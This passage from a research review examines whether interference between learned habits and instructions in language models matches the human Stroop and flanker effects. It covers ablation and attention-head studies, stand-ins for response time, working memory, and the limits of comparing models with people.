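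Hu used this method on InternVL 3.5 4B, one of the models that did better on an incongruent second word when the first was also incongruent. To find features related to conflict, Hu compared images with an incongruent first word to images with a congruent one, keeping the second word incongruent in both. Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that tended to be active together and were more active when both words were incongruent.

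| Errors on an incongruent second word | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| First word congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| First word incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| Difference in percentage points | 15.0 | 38.4 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.11 | 1.71 |

Ablating the features caused many more errors on incongruent second words but had little effect on congruent ones, so the features evidently matter for naming the ink when the word conflicts with it. This does not show that they cause the adaptation. If they did, ablation should have brought the error rates after congruent and incongruent first words closer together, but the model still did much better after an incongruent first word. The difference between the two rates more than doubled in percentage points and shrank only slightly in log-odds (calculated here from the error rates).

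Combining the two methods would test the adaptation more directly. An experimenter could set the features to the values they have after a congruent first word, rather than to zero, while the model processes an image with two incongruent words. If the features carry the adaptation, the error rate should rise from 2.5% towards 17.5%. If it stays near 2.5%, the adaptation must depend on something else.

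Some of the errors may also have come from general damage to the model. After the ablation, it sometimes wrote "ink" over and over in place of the second colour. It had never done this before, and the habit of reading would not produce this error. The features are active in many contexts and have no clear interpretation, so setting them all to zero may put the model in a state it rarely reaches.

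The small effect on congruent words does not rule out damage, because the word and the ink both support the right answer. Neutral second words, such as "table" in green ink, would be a better check. Ablating the same number of other, equally active features in the same layers would also be a better check.

The additional networks that produce the features were trained on a different model, Qwen 3 4B. InternVL's developers built its language component from Qwen 3 4B and changed the weights. Hu argues that the ablation results show the features are still meaningful. The results show that the features affect InternVL's answers, but not that each feature still represents what it did in Qwen.

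Hu also looked for features that respond to the colour red and to the word "red". More features responded to the word in early layers, and more responded to the colour in late layers. Hu compares the early pattern to the way people read words more automatically than they name colours, but a count of features does not measure how strongly they influence the model's answer.

### Attention heads that favour memory or context

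Other researchers have looked for the attention heads that determine whether a model answers with a fact from training or a contradictory statement in the prompt. In an early example, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), the prompts stated, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. For each head, the researchers calculated how much its output raised the logit of "Warsaw" compared with that of "London".

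In Pythia-1.4B, one head promoted the memorised answer more strongly than the others. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. The head promoted geographical words in particular, and the same intervention failed on a dataset with other kinds of facts.

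*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the basic finding that changing the strength of certain attention heads alters the proportion of factual and counterfactual answers. For conflicts between an image and general knowledge, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a small set of heads in the upper layers that push the answer towards what the image shows, while the MLP, the other main component of each layer, reinforces stored knowledge.

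The idea that each head has a fixed role has less support. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and compared prompts containing a single false sentence with prompts containing a paragraph supporting the falsehood. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after the single sentence. With the paragraph, removing two of those four lowered that probability instead. For one of them, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

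The effects of separate interventions were not additive. With the paragraph, the model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but on the top ten only to 0.14. Li and colleagues explain this with a small theoretical model in which the same head can copy from the prompt or recall a fact, depending on what it receives from earlier layers. Removing an earlier head can switch a later one from copying to recall, so removing both may also remove that recall.

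Their solution is to run the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of the chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs, so that changes to one head don't affect the adjustment made to the next. On the proverb endings in Memo Trap, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 26.5% to 74.6% without further training. The gain doesn't necessarily show better control, because the requested word is in the prompt and anything that encourages copying from the prompt would help.

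Wording can affect these studies as it does tests of behaviour, so a head that seems decisive under one wording may matter far less under another. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 models and found that rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more. Some small models that appeared to trust the prompt about who wrote a book had never memorised the answer, so they had no habit to overcome.

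Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The memorised answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Relevant processing may still happen earlier, however. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts within a model's memory, notes that the method is less reliable in early layers. It also lists its focus on attention heads as a limitation, because MLPs play a part in recalling facts.

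Most of these prompts do not tell the model which source to trust, so neither "Warsaw" nor "London" is clearly an error. Adding such an instruction would make the task a test of control. As a baseline for their method, Li and colleagues told Gemma to answer only from memory. It then gave the right capital 50.8% of the time after a false sentence, up from 15.1%. They did not report what the instruction changed inside the model. Measuring each head's contribution to the two logits with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction strengthens "Warsaw", weakens "London", or does both.

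## Where the comparison between people and models breaks down

Finding the parts of a model that produce interference doesn't show that the interference is the same phenomenon psychologists measure in people. People and models differ in what researchers can measure, what they remember, and what it means to have a habit. Some of these differences make a comparison invalid, while others only limit it.

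### Human delays and model errors

Conflict slows people's responses much more than it reduces their accuracy. Zhang, Qiu and Zhao, in *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, measured an average Stroop interference effect of about 52 milliseconds in 1,970 young adults. In the human data that *CogBattery* uses, accuracy on incongruent Stroop items was still 92.5%.

People can take longer over a hard item to avoid a mistake, so their errors reflect only the conflict that the extra time did not resolve. A model that answers without reasoning can't do this. When *CogBattery* compares a 37-point drop in accuracy for models with a 5-point drop for people, it compares all of the models' interference with only part of the interference in people. This is another reason, besides the choice of scale, not to conclude that conflict is inherently stronger in models.

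Milliseconds also cannot be converted to nats, so a researcher can check whether a congruency sequence effect runs in the same direction in people and models, but not whether it is the same size.

### Layers as a substitute for time

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so researchers can find the layer at which an answer settles and treat a later layer as a slower response. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) did this with VGGT, a 24-layer vision transformer, on a task of picking the odd object out. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer VGGT needed, and the correlation between their response times and VGGT's layers was 0.80. The reported statistics imply only 19 data points, each an average over a group of trials, so the correlation for single trials may well be weaker.

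*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) comes closer to an interference task. It tested language models on questions where a tempting wrong answer competes with the right one. On these questions, the models showed signs of favouring the tempting answer first and of settling on an answer later in the forward pass. Measures taken across the layers also predicted human processing better than measures from the final layer alone.

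A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, however early the answer settles. Easy items therefore take as much computation as hard ones, and the depth at which an answer settles does not measure processing time. The layers that best match human data also depend on the human measure. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), early layers fit how long people look at a word, while later layers fit how long people take to choose between two possible next words. A researcher who is free to pick both the layer and the human measure has many chances to find a match.

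To test for interference, the experimenter could record the first layer after which the log-probability margin stays positive, and compare incongruent items with neutral ones. A later layer on incongruent items would show that conflict delays the decision inside the model, even though the model takes no longer to answer.

### Reasoning length as a substitute for time

Reasoning tokens do take time, and on some tasks their number correlates well with human response times. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted people's response times in four areas of reasoning, both across tasks and across items within a task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models chose between possible explanations. Longer items took people longer to read, but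 reasoning length was still related to response time after the researchers adjusted for item length.

Reasoning length did not match human response times in every study. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found no general match between the two. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the match stayed the same when researchers changed the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they ask for, though it tested only two models from one family.

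The most relevant evidence comes from a flanker task in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning raised accuracy on incongruent items from 47% to 91% in one Llama model and from 64% to 99% in a Qwen model. People show the flanker effect mainly in response time, but reasoning length, the proposed substitute for response time in models, was the same on congruent and incongruent items.

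A likely explanation is that reasoning length follows the number of steps a problem needs. For both people and models, a long sum needs more steps than a short one, but conflicting letters add none. But the result may not hold for every kind of conflict. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study in which models used more reasoning tokens on information that contradicted a common association.

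*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same item and found that models wrote more when they were wrong, while people spent less time. A quick human error fits a habitual response made before control takes effect. A long model error looks more like the board-game example, in which Claude Opus 4 considered the right answer several times and then rejected it. So a longer chain of reasoning on incongruent items would not necessarily indicate the same thing as a longer human response time.

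### Effort and avoidance

People find cognitive control effortful. Given a choice between two versions of the Stroop task, they tend to avoid the one with more incongruent items, as Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues recount in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024). A person's score therefore depends partly on how much effort they think the task is worth.

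It is hard to say what would count as effort in a model, since conflict adds no computation when the model answers directly. Reasoning tokens use electricity and cost money, but the operator pays for them. If developers penalised long reasoning during training, a model could learn to act as if reasoning took effort, tending to stop early even when more reasoning would help.

Avoidance is easier to test than effort. An experimenter could give a model some items from an easy list labelled A and a hard list labelled B, then let it choose which list to continue. The experimenter would need to swap the labels between conversations, because a model might favor one label regardless of the list it stands for. In *CogBattery*'s betting task, models could place a low or a high bet on each of their answers, and 37 of the 54 always placed the same bet. A follow-up with 51 of the models used letters for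 the two bets, and 30 of them picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

Even if a model consistently chooses the easy list, it could be avoiding errors, or its training data could have included text about people preferring easy tasks. Using lists on which the model makes equally few errors would rule out only the first explanation.

### Text that stays visible

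A person in a Stroop experiment has to remember the instruction, while a model usually has it in the text it is processing, along with anything else it would otherwise have to remember. De Langis and colleagues found that their six main models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while a typical person can repeat about seven. In a *CogBattery* task, participants studied the same 16 words over five rounds. People recalled 7.2 words in the first round and about 1.5 more in each later round. Models recalled 13.5 in the first round and did not improve, because the list was still in the text they were processing.

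Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that n-back tests fail to measure working memory in models because the earlier items are still in the context. The main consequence for interference tasks is that "forgetting the goal", a common explanation of human lapses, applies poorly to a model. The instruction also stays in the context, though it can lose influence, as it may in a long Stroop list.

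Models also remember their training text better than people remember what they have read. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that this is partly why language models now predict upcoming words much better than human readers can, and they recommend building models with human-like memory for comparisons with people. A model may assign a probability close to 1 to the ending of a quotation that a person only half remembers, so the same test item can set an instruction against a weak habit in a person and a very strong one in a model.

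### Models that have read about the experiment

The Stroop effect is described in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce it without any internal conflict. Crump (2023), in *Simulation 1*, asked GPT-3.5 to act as a participant and make up a response time for each of 24 Stroop items. The model received the whole list at once and wrote all its answers in one reply. Of 23 usable simulated participants, 22 showed a Stroop effect. Every colour answer was correct, and most of the response times ended in zero.

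The made-up times showed a congruency sequence effect, which the prompt had not mentioned. All the simulated participants received the items in the same order, so the effect may be specific to that list. It may also come from published data or descriptions in the training text. Either way, the times are part of the model's answer and don't measure how long anything took.

Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o have the same problem. They instructed the model to respond like a person, and its simulated response times showed 89 milliseconds of interference. The model's uncertainty about its own words, calculated from their log-probabilities, was also higher on incongruent items. This uncertainty was measured rather than simulated, but the model was still imitating a person in a well-known experiment.

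Familiarity with a task matters less when a test scores the answers themselves, because the model does not have to imitate a participant. A model could still score better if its training data described the task and what to ignore. *CogBattery* used published materials and did not test whether models had seen them. Using new redefinitions avoids familiar items, and leaving out the word "Stroop" removes one obvious clue to the task.

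### Many conversations with one model

Zhang and colleagues generated 120 simulated participants from GPT-4o. These are 120 conversations with one model, and the researchers warn that using too many simulated participants would give a false impression of precision. Adding conversations gives a more precise estimate of how GPT-4o responds to those prompts, but it doesn't show how models in general behave.

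Standardised effects, which divide the average effect by the spread of scores, are hard to compare between people and models. The study reports a larger standardised Stroop effect for GPT-4o (0.52) than for people (about 0.37). But the spread among people includes real differences between individuals, while the spread among GPT-4o's conversations comes from the prompts and chance. Testing many different models would be closer to testing many people, though models in the same family resemble each other and the reliability paradox would still make them hard to rank.

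### What counts as a habit

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word whose meaning is irrelevant, so someone who could temporarily stop reading would do the task perfectly. A model told that "doctor" means "forest", by contrast, can't ignore learned word meanings altogether, because it needs them to interpret "forest", "glossary" and the rest of the prompt. It has to set aside the usual meaning of "doctor" while still using the meanings of other words.

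The habit also arises differently in people and models. People learn to read for reasons unrelated to naming colours, and the interference is a side effect. Next-token training directly rewards a model for assigning a high probability to "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". When the model later favours "fonder", it is doing what it was trained to do, and the instruction is just more text that affects its prediction.

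Psychologists who study reward have a stricter test of habit. An animal first earns a reward by pressing a lever, and then the reward starts arriving whether it presses or not. Animals that have had more training take longer to stop pressing. Researchers cannot run this test on a model's trained habits within a conversation, because the model's weights stay fixed and it receives no reward. In experiments on models, "habit" can mean only a strong default that came from training or earlier text, and the word should not suggest that the model is insensitive to consequences.

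### Interference as reasonable uncertainty

If an instruction is further evidence about what comes next, some interference may be what a good predictor should show. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* mentions this implicit-Bayesian interpretation, in which the prompt updates the model's prior expectations about the answer. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule gives:

Margin = (weight of the definition as evidence) − (prior strength)

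"Doctor" starts with a strong preference for "hospital" and "class" doesn't, so the same definition leaves "doctor" with a smaller margin for "forest". But this equation predicts that each nat of prior strength adds a full nat of interference. The measured increase was only 0.114 nats, so the simplest version does not fit.

A more plausible version is that the model assigns some probability to the definition not applying. In an invented example, it assigns a 99% probability to "doctor" meaning "forest" here. If the definition applies, the next word is "forest" with probability 0.6 and almost never "hospital". If it doesn't apply, the next word is "hospital" with probability 0.3. The overall probability is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for "hospital" and about 0.594 for "forest", a log-probability margin of 5.3 nats.

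Now suppose that the probability of "forest" as an associate of "doctor" in ordinary text falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Prior strength rises from 8.0 to 12.6 nats, but the margin stays at 5.3 because nearly all of the probability of "forest" comes from the definition. This version is therefore compatible with a small slope.

The objection is that a stipulated definition leaves no uncertainty about what a word means. If a contract states that "Trademarks" means the names in an exhibit, the word means that in the contract, and the reader's experience of how people normally use it is no reason to doubt the definition. An ideal reader would give the definition a probability of 100%, so no prior, however strong, would cause interference. On this view, any remaining interference is a mistake.

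That seems right about the meaning of the word, but a reader who is sure of a definition can still be unsure what the writer will write next, because writers sometimes forget their own definitions. A base model is trained to predict text, so it is reasonable for it to leave some probability on "hospital". This is much harder to justify for an instruction-tuned model that has to answer "using only this glossary".

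Under both readings, stronger priors should cause more interference, so prior strength alone can't show which is correct. A better test would add a sentence to both the conflict and control prompts stating that the definition is deliberate and applies without exception. If interference persisted, that would count against the Bayesian reading, but a reduction would be harder to interpret because the added sentence might also help a model overcome a habit.

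### Answers that reject the instruction

A model may also give the habitual answer because it interprets the instruction as a mistake. Participants in a laboratory know that a strange rule is deliberate. A strange request to a chatbot may be a slip, and it is sometimes more helpful to treat it as one. Scoring the resulting answer as a failure of control would mistake an interpretation of the user's intent for a habit.

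There is little direct evidence that models conclude an instruction is wrong. De Langis and colleagues quote reasoning in which models second-guessed their tasks. In the flanker task, one wrote, "Maybe the middle letter isn't the exact center, but the third in the sequence." In a card-sorting task, the instructions said to keep a rule that worked, but another model wondered whether the rule had changed just after learning that it was correct. Neither model concluded that the instruction was wrong. Hermes-4 came closer in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, when it decided that the request for Russian translations had probably been an error. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined an answer.

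The matched control condition removes part of this problem. "Class means forest" is about as odd as "doctor means forest", so a general suspicion of odd definitions affects both prompts and cancels out. Suspicion that depends on the particular word would not cancel out, since "small means big" looks more like a slip than "class means big". But antonyms produced the least interference of the four kinds of redefinition, which suggests that suspicion was not the main cause of the interference in those models. This argument is weakened by the fact that the antonym questions were worded differently.

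An experimenter can test for such judgements by giving a reason for the rule, such as a code in a game, and by allowing the reply "possible error in instruction". If habitual answers turn into error reports, the model detected the conflict and rejected the instruction. If the model keeps answering "hospital" despite both changes, the answer is more likely to be a habit.

### Whether the tasks measure one ability

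Psychologists group the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks as tests of cognitive control. (In a go/no-go task, people respond to one signal and withhold the response to another.) If models had a corresponding ability, a model's flanker score should help predict its Stroop score.

*CogBattery* tested this by sorting its 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. The researchers set aside one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task, first from the main pattern shared by the other 12 tasks and then with added information from tasks in the same group. The added information reduced prediction error by 3.02%, with an interval from −5.85% to 6.01%. The researchers also tried all 600,600 other ways of sorting the tasks into groups of those sizes, and 14.62% did at least as well.

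Much of what the tasks share seems to be general capability. The main pattern accounted for 39% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Stroop scores correlated with digit span at 0.44 in models, compared with 0.06 in people.

This does not prove that the psychological groups are meaningless for models. In 100 simulations with groupings about as strong as those in one human sample, the interval for the gain excluded zero only 26 times, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence against such a grouping. The comparison with random groupings was much more sensitive. In 97 of the simulations, at most 5% of random groupings matched the real one. In the actual data 14.62% did, which counts against a grouping of that strength. However, the researchers ran the simulations after seeing the main results, and the human grouping is itself uncertain.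 On the five tasks that 345 people had also done, the interval for the difference between people and models included zero.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* also finds that models can be strong in one ability and weak in another, even though the two are linked in people, but its label for the weaker ability is questionable. The table shows the six main models without extended reasoning. In the card-sorting task, participants work out from feedback whether to sort by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning.

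| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker accuracy, incongruent items | About 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting: correct | 12–32% | 77% |
| Card sorting: old rule used after a change | 2–9% | 12% |
| Card sorting: other errors | 60–81% | 9% |

We would expect a habit to make the models stick to the old rule, but they made this error less often than people did. Random choice among the three rules would be correct about a third of the time, so most of the models had probably not learned any rule from the feedback. That is a serious weakness, but it is poor evidence of weak control, because a model must learn a rule before it can fail to override it. The flanker scores are better evidence of weak control, and reasoning largely removed the weakness they showed.

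De Langis and colleagues also report that, unlike in people, larger memory capacity was not associated with better control in models. With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.8 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

### A theory that produces both habit and control

Despite these differences, habit and control might arise in many kinds of learning system. Moskovitz and colleagues derive both from the single aim of solving many tasks while keeping behaviour simple to describe. Their theory builds on the minimum-description-length principle, which favours the explanation that compresses data best.

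Their simulated agent has two neural networks that receive the same input. A default network learns a simple summary of what the agent usually does. A control network chooses the agent's actions, and the agent pays a penalty when it departs from the default. Training maximises:

Reward − λ × (complexity of the default + divergence of control from the default)

The value of λ sets how much simplicity matters. In the Stroop simulation, the agent practised reading words more often than naming colours, and the default network learned to respond to the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction. It formed this reading habit without being programmed to, because reading was the simplest summary of the agent's behaviour.

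Suppose the default gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1 when it receives the word "red". If the ink is also red and the control network gives "red" 0.95, the divergence is 0.02 nats. If the ink is blue and the control network gives "blue" 0.95, the divergence is 2.0 nats, so the penalty is large only when the word and the ink conflict.

This penalty pulls the control network's answer towards the default, so the simulated agent needs more cycles to reach a response threshold on incongruent items. It also makes the agent prefer lists with less conflict, as people do. The same model reproduced the reversal in MacLeod and Dunbar's shape-naming experiment. In a further simulation, the model trained only on neutral items and then got most incongruent items right, though it still showed interference. Like the network of Cohen and colleagues, it could exercise control successfully despite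 a graded pull towards habit. This is relevant to Patel and colleagues' claim that transformers lack executive control.

The theory partly supports the analogy, because nothing in its objective is specific to brains. Developers of language models also often penalise divergence from an earlier version of the model during reinforcement learning. But that penalty applies only in training, so a finished model is not penalised for an unusual answer. Moskovitz and colleagues' model also has two separate networks by design, a division that an ordinary language model lacks. Their simulations match qualitative patterns but not exact response times, and they leave out the slower, less accurate responses that follow a switch between tasks. In a separate reward-learning task, the two networks took on the classic habitual and goal-directed roles only under carefully chosen settings.

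Researchers could still use the divergence as a measure by comparing a model's next-word probabilities with and without the instruction. In the earlier quotation example, the instruction raised "heavy" from 0.001 to 0.60 and lowered "fonder" from 0.90 to 0.30. If the other words kept their relative probabilities, the divergence is about 3.5 nats. Under the theory, items with larger divergences should show more interference. But a model that follows the instruction perfectly moves even further from its default, so a large divergence is not a sign of poor control.

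### Inferences that survive the differences

How much these differences matter depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Claims about a single model, tested against its own neutral items, are the safest because they require no comparison with people. Claims that models and people show effects in the same direction can also be sound, but comparing the sizes of those effects requires a shared scale, which doesn't exist yet.

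| Inference | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A habit interferes with an instruction in this model | Yes, with matched neutral items and a rule that is clearly deliberate. Missing response times don't matter. |
| Stronger associations interfere more, in models as in people | Yes as a pattern, but uncertainty about the instruction could also produce it. |
| Models suffer more interference than people | No. People turn much of their interference into delay. |
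| Models find conflict effortful | No. Neither reasoning length nor divergence shows a cost to the model. |
| A model processes conflict as people do because its simulated response times look human | No. The model may know the published results. |
| A model that does well on a Stroop task will resist other habits | Not without testing the other habits. The score may mostly reflect general capability. |
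| Habit and control can come from a single learning objective | Yes in simulation, which leaves open whether they do in language models. |
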